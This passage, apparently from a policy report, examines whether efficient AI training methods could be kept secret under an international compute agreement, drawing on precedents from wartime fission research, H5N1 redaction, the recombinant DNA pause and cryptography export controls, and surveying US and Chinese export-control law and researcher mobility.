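Physicists at Columbia University had found the same thing. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, disliked secrecy but agreed to hold the papers back, and at the end of March Szilard's circle cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, so that the date of receipt secured their claim to the discovery, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan nearly worked. Two prominent British physicists supported it, a rival laboratory in Washington promised to join, and the Danish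 physicist Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts. The organisers also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science on principle, and he could hardly imagine everyone keeping an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If others broke it first, they would get the credit, and his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. An American news release had made matters worse by wrongly implying that the Washington group had already announced the French discovery.

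On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. Weart found that only one group besides the French, at Columbia, had been doing a similar experiment at the time. Szilard had needed only one other laboratory to agree, and its refusal ended the scheme.

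### Delay

A delay burdens authors less than permanent withholding, because they eventually get to publish. The employer or the journal usually decides, based on whether the result would still do harm if published now. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the American government, suggested in *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) that a dangerous finding about influenza might wait until countermeasures were widely available. An efficient training method has no equivalent countermeasure, so the parties would have no obvious point at which to release it.

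Delays also buy less time than one might expect. Take again the non-party that has a hundredth of the necessary computation and whose methods improve 10× a year, so that its lag is two years. Suppose the parties publish their half of the progress a year late. After *t* years the non-party has *t* years' worth of the open half and *t* − 1 years' worth of the delayed half, so its methods have improved by a factor of

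10^(*t*/2 + (*t* − 1)/2)

This reaches 100 when *t* is 2.5, so a one-year delay adds six months to the lag. In general, the increase in the lag is the length of the delay multiplied by the share of progress it covers, as long as the delay is shorter than the lag. A six-month delay on half of all progress would add three months.

### Results without methods

Authors can also announce what they achieved but leave out how. In 2019 the makers of Pluribus, a program that beats professional poker players, published pseudocode but not the complete program, to protect players and online poker companies. Withholding the program hinders casual cheats, but a good laboratory could write one from the pseudocode.

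The most serious attempt at this kind of redaction involved influenza. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 rarely infects people, but about 60% of people with known infections had died. The two teams had already submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* when the American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments, according to official statements reprinted in *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2013).

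The recommendation was not binding, and the journals would consider it only if health officials and researchers with a legitimate need could still get the details. The government never found a secure way to provide them. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 participants, who read both the full and the redacted papers and concluded that redaction was not viable. Laboratories worldwide needed to know which mutations to watch for, and a knowledgeable virologist could work out the missing parts because the methods were not new.

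Basic research is normally exempt from export controls if the researchers share it freely, but redaction unexpectedly disqualified the papers, according to *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*, an article from CIDRAP, an American centre for infectious-disease research. Fouchier needed a Dutch export licence, which he got in April 2012, as CIDRAP reported in *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds. This left the legal position unclear, as Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) notes.

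By then the NSABB had changed its mind. After a second review in March, it unanimously approved a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 to approve Fouchier's, subject to corrections (*Findings and Recommendations*, 2012). The majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and could help countries prepare for a pandemic. The minority thought Fouchier's revised paper gave immediate and direct help to anyone who wanted to make the virus.

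Withholding methods would be easier for parties to an AI agreement in one respect, because no public-health service needs the details of a better optimiser and so they would not have to build a secure channel to hundreds of laboratories. But even if an announcement omits the method, rivals can still learn that the gain is possible and often where to look, as they could from OpenAI's announcement of o1. To prevent this, a company would also have to hide the result, which is difficult if it wants to sell the product.

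### Review before publication

Authors are poor judges of whether to withhold their own results, partly because they want to publish them and partly because they may not see what they have found. By June 1940, Szilard had withheld his own paper on reactor design and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back another. Turner's paper described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium, though he did not realise it. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reporting that they had observed the first and most essential step on that route. They had not connected their work with fission.

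The protests that followed helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a review system. He chaired a small committee under the National Academy of Sciences and asked journal editors to send it papers on fission before printing them. Its members passed manuscripts around by post, cleared the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of scientists. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with the original date and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Weart says that within a few weeks the committee had imposed total censorship on American fission research, without government involvement.

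How much this hindered Germany is disputed. The results that Columbia withheld in 1940 included Fermi's measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. That made graphite, a form of carbon, a good moderator (the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium). German physicists tested graphite in January 1941, measured much higher absorption and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thought publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

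Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, recalculated the wartime measurements and concluded instead that the German figure was only about 20% too high, and that the Americans had made the same kind of error. Germany's real problem was that its graphite contained too much boron, a strong neutron absorber. The best German graphite available absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the graphite Fermi used in the first reactor in December 1942. A German physicist identified the boron within months, and the army knew about it when it ruled out graphite in February 1942, but it considered purer graphite practically impossible to make. The Americans made theirs from an unusually clean petroleum coke they had found in Pennsylvania. If Park and colleagues are right, Fermi's number would have been of little use to Germany without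 the coke, much as a training method is of little use to a state without the chips to run it.

MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a study of Szilard by the researcher Katja Grace, takes the middle position that his secrecy efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the project was far behind for other reasons.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to a short profile by the website Scientific Russia. Parties to an AI agreement would similarly risk drawing attention to a promising technique if papers on it suddenly stopped. Withholding papers across a whole field would reveal less, but it would require many more people to cooperate.

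#### A review board for training methods

Modern reviewers would need a written test. The NSABB proposed one for influenza research in November 2012. Its four parts are that the work makes a virus more dangerous in a way that could do substantial harm, that the harm could come soon, that defences are missing or inadequate, and that a reader could misuse the findings with little further information and readily accessible skills and materials. The board admitted that each part takes judgement and cited its own divided vote as evidence of how subjective such assessments are.

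This test fits training methods badly, because a method does no harm by itself and its value to a reader depends on the reader's chips. A treaty board would more likely ask how much computation a method saves, and it would often have to answer from small experiments, which can mislead. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a board that withheld every method that cut computation at least tenfold might have cleared the transformer after a small test. The inventors' description would not have helped much either, since in 2017 they presented the transformer chiefly as a better way to translate between languages.

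Breit's committee could reach American physicists through a few journal editors, whereas AI researchers can put papers online themselves. Many use arXiv, a preprint server that also covers mathematics, physics and other sciences. Its moderators check submissions but do not referee them, and it received roughly 24,000 in October 2024. If just one in fifty concerned training efficiency, a board would have had almost 500 papers to read that month, while the NSABB needed several months and two rounds of review to deal with two papers.

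Automated screening could reduce the number of papers that people must review, but authors would still have reason to make their results sound unimportant. Hagendorff lists such downplaying among the side effects of risk assessment before publication. The NSABB's remedy was to identify dangerous work when scientists propose it instead of when a manuscript is ready. For AI, that would mean reviewing projects inside universities and companies, with employers and funders enforcing the decisions. A board could then stop a paper before dozens of people had read the draft, but it would need access to much more unpublished research.

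### Pausing experiments instead of papers

Molecular biologists went further in 1974 and put off the experiments themselves. They had learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, and some feared they might accidentally create new infections. In July, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking colleagues throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

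Many scientists protested, but they all observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict safety rules. The following year the US National Institutes of Health, which funded the great majority of the research, issued detailed guidelines and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them.

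This pause was easier to keep than a halt on efficiency research would be. A biologist could tell from the letter whether a planned experiment was on the list. If the fears were justified, the researchers' own laboratories would be among the first places at risk. The pause also lasted only seven months before the conference reconsidered it, so nobody lost much by waiting. The scope of a ban on efficiency research would be harder to define, because almost any training experiment can reveal a way to train with less computation, and the ban might have to last for decades. Hagendorff opposes any restriction on foundational machine-learning research because its uses are so varied, and would limit only narrow applied fields such as fake media. However, he was writing about misuse by individuals and did not consider agreements that cap computation.

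### Why some restraint held

Having few authors helps, but it does not guarantee success. The 1939 scheme failed because of one laboratory in Paris, and the redaction of the H5N1 influenza papers failed although there were only two of them, while the 1974 pause held across a whole field. Recognising the danger is not enough either. Everyone involved with the H5N1 papers knew why they were sensitive, but redaction failed because the people who needed the details were too widely scattered. People who don't fully recognise the danger can do damage even when they all mean well, as the letter from Berkeley showed.

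The behaviour of rivals mattered most in the fission case. When the first French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no longer any secret to keep. Eugene Wigner, another physicist in Szilard's circle, told a British colleague that American scientists were willing to cooperate but knew they could lose out if others published and they did not. By the time Breit wrote to the editors in June 1940, scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission because of the war, so American authors had less reason to fear that a competitor abroad would publish the same result first. The biologists of 1974 did not have to worry about this, since everyone had stopped.

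Today's situation in AI is more like that of 1939, because the leading developers work in rival countries and many smaller groups also publish useful methods. If one capable developer outside the agreement keeps publishing, every non-party can read its papers, including states that could never have found the methods themselves. Withholding a method stops being useful once the outsider finds and publishes it. In the earlier example, the parties withheld half of all progress and the non-party lagged by four years. If the outsider published methods that accounted for half of the withheld progress, the withheld share would fall to a quarter and the lag to two years and eight months.

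Szilard's answer to this in 1939 was that the Americans should stay silent even after the French physicist Joliot-Curie had published, because "we could know his results and he would not know our results". He expected that disadvantage to persuade Joliot-Curie to withhold his results too. The parties to an AI agreement would have the same advantage, and their silence would still protect whatever the outsider had not found. It might also put pressure on an outside developer that wanted access to their research. Hagendorff argues against the excuse that somebody else will do it anyway, because another developer isn't certain to make the discovery and restraint can spread by example.

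Both arguments need time to work, and meanwhile the parties' own scientists would lose credit for their discoveries. Szilard saw this problem and suggested extra pay for young physicists who agreed not to publish. A company can pay its staff not to publish, as the frontier developers already do, but a university researcher's career depends on publications, so voluntary restraint would probably fail first at universities.

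## Classification and export-control law

A government can try to compel researchers to stay silent if they will not do so voluntarily. Suppose a university group in the United States finds a training method that halves the computation needed for a given capability. The group has a professor, two American students and a postdoctoral researcher from a non-party, and it plans to post a preprint next week. By the lag formula, a halving saves a non-party 3.6 months if its methods otherwise improve 10× a year, and about seven months if they improve 3.2× a year. The government would like to keep the method secret. It has several tools under American law, but most are poorly suited to this case.

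### Classification

Under President Obama's 2009 executive order, American officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. The order therefore doesn't cover a method that a research group developed without government money, however important the method is.

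Even when the federal government funds "fundamental research", it must classify the results if it wants to restrict them, unless a statute provides another way. President Reagan set this rule in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which he issued in 1985 after a dispute about Soviet access to American universities. The directive covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. An agency that funded the group would therefore have to classify the project, preferably before it began, and people without security clearances could no longer work on it. The directive is only presidential policy, so a later president could replace it without Congress.

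Classification would work better at companies, because the government could hire a developer and classify whatever the developer produced under the contract. But it would not cover research that companies pay for themselves, which is most frontier research.

The government can also classify its own knowledge about AI, though this does not make a company's training methods secret. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the tests used to decide which models the scheme covers may be classified, and that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals-intelligence service, makes that decision. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the framework was still unpublished in October.

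### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released the data. Such data is classified automatically, regardless of who had the idea or who paid for it, so lawyers call it "born secret". People who pass it on with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another state can go to prison, and the government can ask a court to block publication.

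The government has rarely used the rule against private research. It did so in 2001, when the Department of Energy classified a laser method for enriching uranium that an Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed.

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover AI, so Congress would have to pass a new law. If that law copied the Act's definition of Restricted Data and restricted "all data on reducing the computation needed to train an AI model", a university group's new training method would be secret from the moment a student saw the result. The professor would then break the law by discussing it with a postdoctoral researcher. The group might not realise this in time, because nobody knows that a training method saves computation until someone tries it, whereas a physicist could tell in advance that an experiment concerned nuclear weapons.

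#### *United States v. The Progressive*

Courts have tested the born-secret rule against a publisher only once. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who wanted to show that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb stifled public debate. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the main idea of the bomb's design from encyclopaedias, government publications, factory visits and interviews. The magazine sent material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the material contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite the article without that data, but the editors refused.

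The government sued in March. It argued that even if Morland had found every piece in public sources, combining them made the article secret. Judge Robert Warren granted a temporary order and then, on 26 March, an injunction. He accepted that nobody could build a bomb from the article alone, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. American courts treat orders against publication with great suspicion, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the papers were historical and no statute specifically covered them. He also reasoned that wrongly letting the magazine publish, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", would be a worse error than wrongly infringing its rights.

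In May a researcher working for the defence found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, before the appeal court had ruled, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

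The injunction therefore held for about six months. No higher court ruled on the case, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule can constitutionally bind people who work something out for themselves. The lawsuit also confirmed to every foreign government that Morland was roughly right. A suit against the hypothetical university group would likewise reveal that somebody had found a way to halve training costs.

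A temporary court order against publishing a single method delays a non-party only if it lasts longer than the non-party would need to reach the capability anyway. A six-month order would not delay a state two years from the capability, because the state would still learn the method in time to use it.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government impose secrecy on private inventions it doesn't own. The Patent Office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency considers disclosure harmful, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the office can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who violates it can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Inventors who comply can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders were in force in 2022,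 and the office issues about a hundred new ones in a typical year. Most of them cover inventions in which the government already had an interest.

The Patent Office has a chance to stop the university group from publishing only if the group files for a patent before posting its preprint. But American law lets inventors file up to a year after publishing, so academics can post first, and an order issued afterwards has no secret left to protect. The group may well not file at all, because patents on mathematical methods are hard to get and hard to enforce, since nobody can easily tell from a finished model how it was trained. For the same reason, AI companies usually prefer to keep a training method as a trade secret, which never passes through the Patent Office.

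### Export controls and the freedom to publish

Export controls cover more private work than classification does. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, apply to technology as well as goods and software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A description of a training method could meet that definition.

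The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* treats technology as exported when someone sends it out of the country or releases it, or source code, to a foreign person inside the United States. The second kind of transfer is called a "deemed export". A conversation can count as a release because the definition in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15*, an online copy of the rule, includes oral and written exchanges. The law treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States, according to the bureau's official guidance, *Deemed exports*. If the method were a controlled technology, explaining it to the postdoctoral researcher at a whiteboard would require the same licence as emailing it to a laboratory in that researcher's home country.

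Two exemptions usually protect universities from export controls. The first, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* as in force in April 2026, covers technology and software published without restriction, including on a public website. It also covers material, and the text names algorithms, that authors send to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, if they intend it to become public on acceptance. The second exemption covers results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish, so the group can discuss the method freely before the preprint appears.

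Both exemptions depend on openness. If the group kept its method secret, perhaps to found a company, the regulations would then apply to it. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, warns its researchers that they also lose the exemption if they accept a sponsor's right to approve publication or restrictions on the nationality of participants. Fouchier's redacted influenza paper faced the same problem. Under current law, the group can remove its method from export control by making it public, which is the opposite of what parties to an agreement would want.

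Whether an item covered by the regulations needs a licence depends mostly on whether it appears on the Commerce Control List. BIS labels all other covered items EAR99, and exporters can send these almost anywhere without a licence, except to embargoed countries, blacklisted organisations and certain military users.

### American law on AI in late 2026

The United States briefly put AI models on that list. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not released the weights. The entry did not cover training methods. As those methods improved, developers could have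 trained equally capable models with less computation and stayed below the threshold, a weakness of any limit on computation.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal deleted entry 4E091. The main new controls in the November rule concern chips and the data centres that rent them out. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. This limit applies whatever methods the companies use.

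The US government also tried to control access to finished models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic, requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter two weeks later exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos. The department withdrew all the controls on 30 June, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

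The department had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for something not otherwise restricted. Such letters normally concern particular customers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security, and a worldwide ban was unprecedented. The department also cited a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the legal basis was weak, because someone who queries the model never sees its weights, architecture or source code, so the provider has released no technology.

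A training method would fit export-control law better than access to a chatbot does. A researcher who explains the method reveals the technology itself, so a letter to a frontier developer could restrict what its foreign staff may learn. A letter to the hypothetical university group would be much weaker, because the group could still publish the method, which would end the control.

None of these measures put training methods on the control list. The group could legally sell its method to most Chinese companies without a licence, as long as it kept the method private. The same gap exists for data, which may account for much of the measured progress. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that American firms sell specialised training data to Chinese laboratories while policymakers concentrate on chips, and argues that the government could stop the sales under existing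 law.

BIS could fill the gap quickly with 0Y521, a temporary category for items that officials want to control while they decide on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests using it for AI models. BIS has used it for AI software once, in January 2020, to restrict software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images, but only if the software had a particular combination of features. Officials could define the software that narrowly because they had one application in mind. In 2018, BIS had also asked the public how it might control AI more generally, with neural networks and reinforcement learning among its examples, but no general control followed.

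### China and the Wassenaar Arrangement

American controls alone would be of limited use, since Chinese laboratories also hold many efficient methods. China has at least two relevant systems. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and services with military uses. A separate catalogue lists civilian technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence, whether they are transferred by sale, investment or joint research. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, China added to this catalogue the technology for recommending content to individual users, along with several kinds of speech and language software, so the sale then needed Beijing's consent. In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced a review of whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore,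 complied with the rules on technology exports.

Like the American geospatial entry, the Chinese entries describe applications. A general method for training models with less computation does not obviously fall under any of them, and DeepSeek and Alibaba have published such methods. China has drafted much broader rules for rare-earth technology. Those controls, introduced in October 2025 and suspended a month later, covered transfer by any means, including teaching, consulting and employment. Even those rules exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) warn in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models in the same way.

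The main international forum for such lists is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to coordinate controls on arms and on civilian goods with military uses. It succeeded the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. Members agree on a common list by consensus, and each applies it through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. The controls extend to technology "required" for a listed item, meaning the know-how specifically responsible for reaching the controlled performance. In 2006 the members agreed on best practices for intangible transfers, such as emails, phone calls and training, and encouraged one another to control them by law. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt everywhere.

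The Wassenaar Arrangement would not restrict the university group's method. The method is not required for any item on the common list, and posting the preprint would put it in the public domain, which the arrangement does not control. The arrangement would also be a poor basis for an AI agreement between the United States and China, because China is not a member and Russia, which is, can block any new entry. The parties would need their own list and a treaty duty to write it into national law.

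### What happened with cryptography

Cryptography is the closest precedent, because governments tried to contain mathematical methods that university researchers and companies had found for themselves. Until the 1970s, most serious work on codes took place inside intelligence agencies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without exchanging a key beforehand. Researchers at the British agency GCHQ had found the main ideas between 1970 and 1974 and kept them secret until 1997, but this did not prevent others from rediscovering them.

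In July 1977, an NSA employee warned the publisher of several journals in a letter that publishing papers on cryptography might violate arms-export law. Stanford's lawyers were worried enough that Hellman presented his students' results on their behalf at a conference that autumn, since a tenured professor could better withstand a lawsuit. The next year, the government imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications, one for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and the other for a cheap voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. Both sets of inventors went to the press, and the government rescinded the orders within months.

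The NSA then tried persuasion. At the agency's request, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which recommended in 1981 that authors send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors did not have to make them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Many researchers cooperated and the NSA seldom objected, so the arrangement was fairly painless but withheld very little. Its weakness showed in 1989, when the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast encryption by one of the company's researchers, Ralph Merkle. A copy had already reached John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

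#### From munitions to free speech

Under export law, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. From 1992 it readily approved mass-market software for export only if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible values. Companies such as Netscape therefore sold Americans a browser with strong encryption and gave everyone else a version with weaker encryption. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message from the weaker version using idle computers.

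Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the strong encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached the internet and other countries. The US government investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 the MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. Anyone could legally export the book, scan it and run the code. The regulations in force in April 2026 still exempt a printed book of encryption source code, but they do not automatically exempt the same code on a disk.

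Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he would need a licence as an arms exporter. He sued in 1995, and the following year Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on it. The government then moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to Commerce Department control, and Patel ruled against the new rules too. An appeal court panel upheld her ruling by two votes to one in May 1999, because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and authors no prompt appeal to a judge. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government allowed companies to export most encryption products after a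 review and let authors post source code online if they notified officials.

As with *The Progressive*, the government backed down before a higher court could settle the question. A university group ordered not to publish its training method could cite Bernstein's victories, but those rulings would not bind another court. A judge might also treat a method for building dangerous AI more like Morland's article than like Snuffle.

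#### Why the controls failed

Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the failure of American export controls on encryption to academic publication, open-source software and pressure from industry, which reinforced one another. Because the methods were public, foreign companies could sell encryption products that American companies could not, and a 1999 survey found 805 such products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies could then tell Congress that the rules were costing them sales without keeping encryption from anybody. The growth of online shopping also gave millions of people a use for encryption, so the government was restricting a technology that its own economy needed.

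Defenders reply that the controls delayed strong encryption even though they could not prevent it. This is at least partly true. For most of the 1990s the standard foreign versions of American software had weak encryption or none, which presumably made the NSA's work easier. Companies also hesitated to build encryption into products if that meant maintaining two versions. But the controls also harmed security later, because many websites kept supporting the weak export ciphers long after they had any reason to. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could use these ciphers to break supposedly secure connections.

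However, the controls slowed the spread of encryption to ordinary users, who used whatever came with their browser. A foreign government with good mathematicians could read the papers and write its own software. An AI agreement would need to delay non-parties that run secret training projects, and these are much more like that government than like ordinary users. Similar controls would probably delay them hardly at all once the relevant papers were published.

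### How AI methods differ

AI developers have a strong reason to cooperate with export controls that software companies in the 1990s lacked. Netscape wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, which meant shipping the code. A frontier developer can sell the use of its models without exporting its training methods, which are worth more if kept secret. Export controls would therefore reinforce the secrecy that developers already maintain. They would also apply fully to these methods, because unpublished commercial research doesn't qualify for the exemptions.

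The methods' wide range of uses is a greater obstacle. An encryption program protects messages, whereas a better way of training neural networks may be useful for translation, drug discovery and weapons. Controlling it would burden all of these uses to restrict one. Cremean (2026) argues for similar reasons that AI export controls must be narrowly written. A proposed American law, the ENFORCE Act, would instead give BIS wide authority to license exports of AI systems and to control what American laboratories may do with foreign laboratories. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objects that such policies may fail to separate dangerous systems from ordinary commercial ones.

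A narrow rule for training methods would be hard to write. Control lists work best with a number that an exporter can look up, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a chip. For a training method, that number would be the share of computation it saves, but the share can depend on the size of the model, as it does with the transformer. If the list covered methods that save at least half, the university group might find that its method saved 30% in small models and 60% in large ones, and not know whether it needed a licence. If the list described particular methods instead, it would show foreign laboratories which ones were most valuable. The government could classify the list, as the 2026 order permits for its tests of models, but then researchers who weren't allowed to read it couldn't tell whether their methods were covered.

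Private discovery makes this worse, because the government would usually learn of an AI method only when somebody reported it, filed for a patent or published it. The wartime fission project and its successors worked mainly in government laboratories, so officials knew what the secrets were and who held them. AI models may soon become another way for methods to spread. Just Security points out that frontier models can probably already generate technical information that export law controls, and that the law was designed for discrete transfers. A model that is good at AI research could suggest an efficient training method to a foreign user without its developer knowing.

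The law is therefore weaker where a university wants to publish than where a company already wants secrecy. To bind the invented group, the United States would need a new statute that covered private research, named the methods without revealing them and survived the constitutional challenge that the government avoided in 1979 and 2000. Even then, the statute would restrain only what the four researchers say and write, so the postdoctoral researcher could still go home knowing the method.

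## Limits on the movement of researchers

A party could keep people like the postdoctoral researcher from taking methods home by forbidding researchers to leave, refusing to admit people from non-parties, or paying researchers well enough that they choose to stay in permitted work. China tightened its exit controls in 2026, the United States has made entry harder, and Western governments paid former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s to stay where they were.

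### What papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people carry and pass on by working together, and that papers and code do not fully record. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to copy a new gas laser from Canada. He found none that had built a working laser from published descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had all been in personal contact with someone who already had one.

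In AI, some of this knowledge concerns keeping a large training run stable. The model's error can suddenly jump and fail to recover, which wastes the work of thousands of chips. Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM mentions about 20 such jumps. The engineers went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before each jump and skipped the next few hundred batches of data. In the same year, Meta published its logbook for OPT-175B. Its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware faults. Developers rarely publish such records now, but the people who work on a run remember what went wrong and what fixed it.

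Researchers also remember which experiments failed. In 2021 a Google team retested dozens of published changes to the transformer and found that most hardly helped. A newcomer with only the original papers would have to repeat many of those tests, whereas a member of the team could name the few changes worth trying. Some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, and finding out which takes a lot of computation. A non-party with few chips can't do that testing itself, so it would benefit more than a developer with many chips from hiring somebody who had seen the results.

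### Hiring and employment contracts

AI companies evidently value what researchers know. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Former OpenAI employees, including the GPT-3 paper's first author, founded Anthropic in 2021 and released a competing chatbot two years later. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper have left Google at some point, most of them to start companies. These examples suggest that researchers take methods with them when they move, but don't prove it, because these people were also unusually able and much of what they knew was already public.

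Chipmaking offers a better-documented case. Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, left in 2009 and joined its Korean rival Samsung two years later, after his non-compete agreement expired. TSMC sued to protect its trade secrets, and in 2015 Taiwan's highest court upheld an order that kept him from working for Samsung until the end of that year. By then Samsung was already mass-producing chips as advanced as TSMC's. Liang later became joint head of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker.

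Hiring does not spread all know-how, however. Mertens and colleagues found a 61-fold gap in efficiency between AI developers, even though people in the industry often change jobs. A single recruit may know only part of a method, and the new employer may lack the data or software it depends on.

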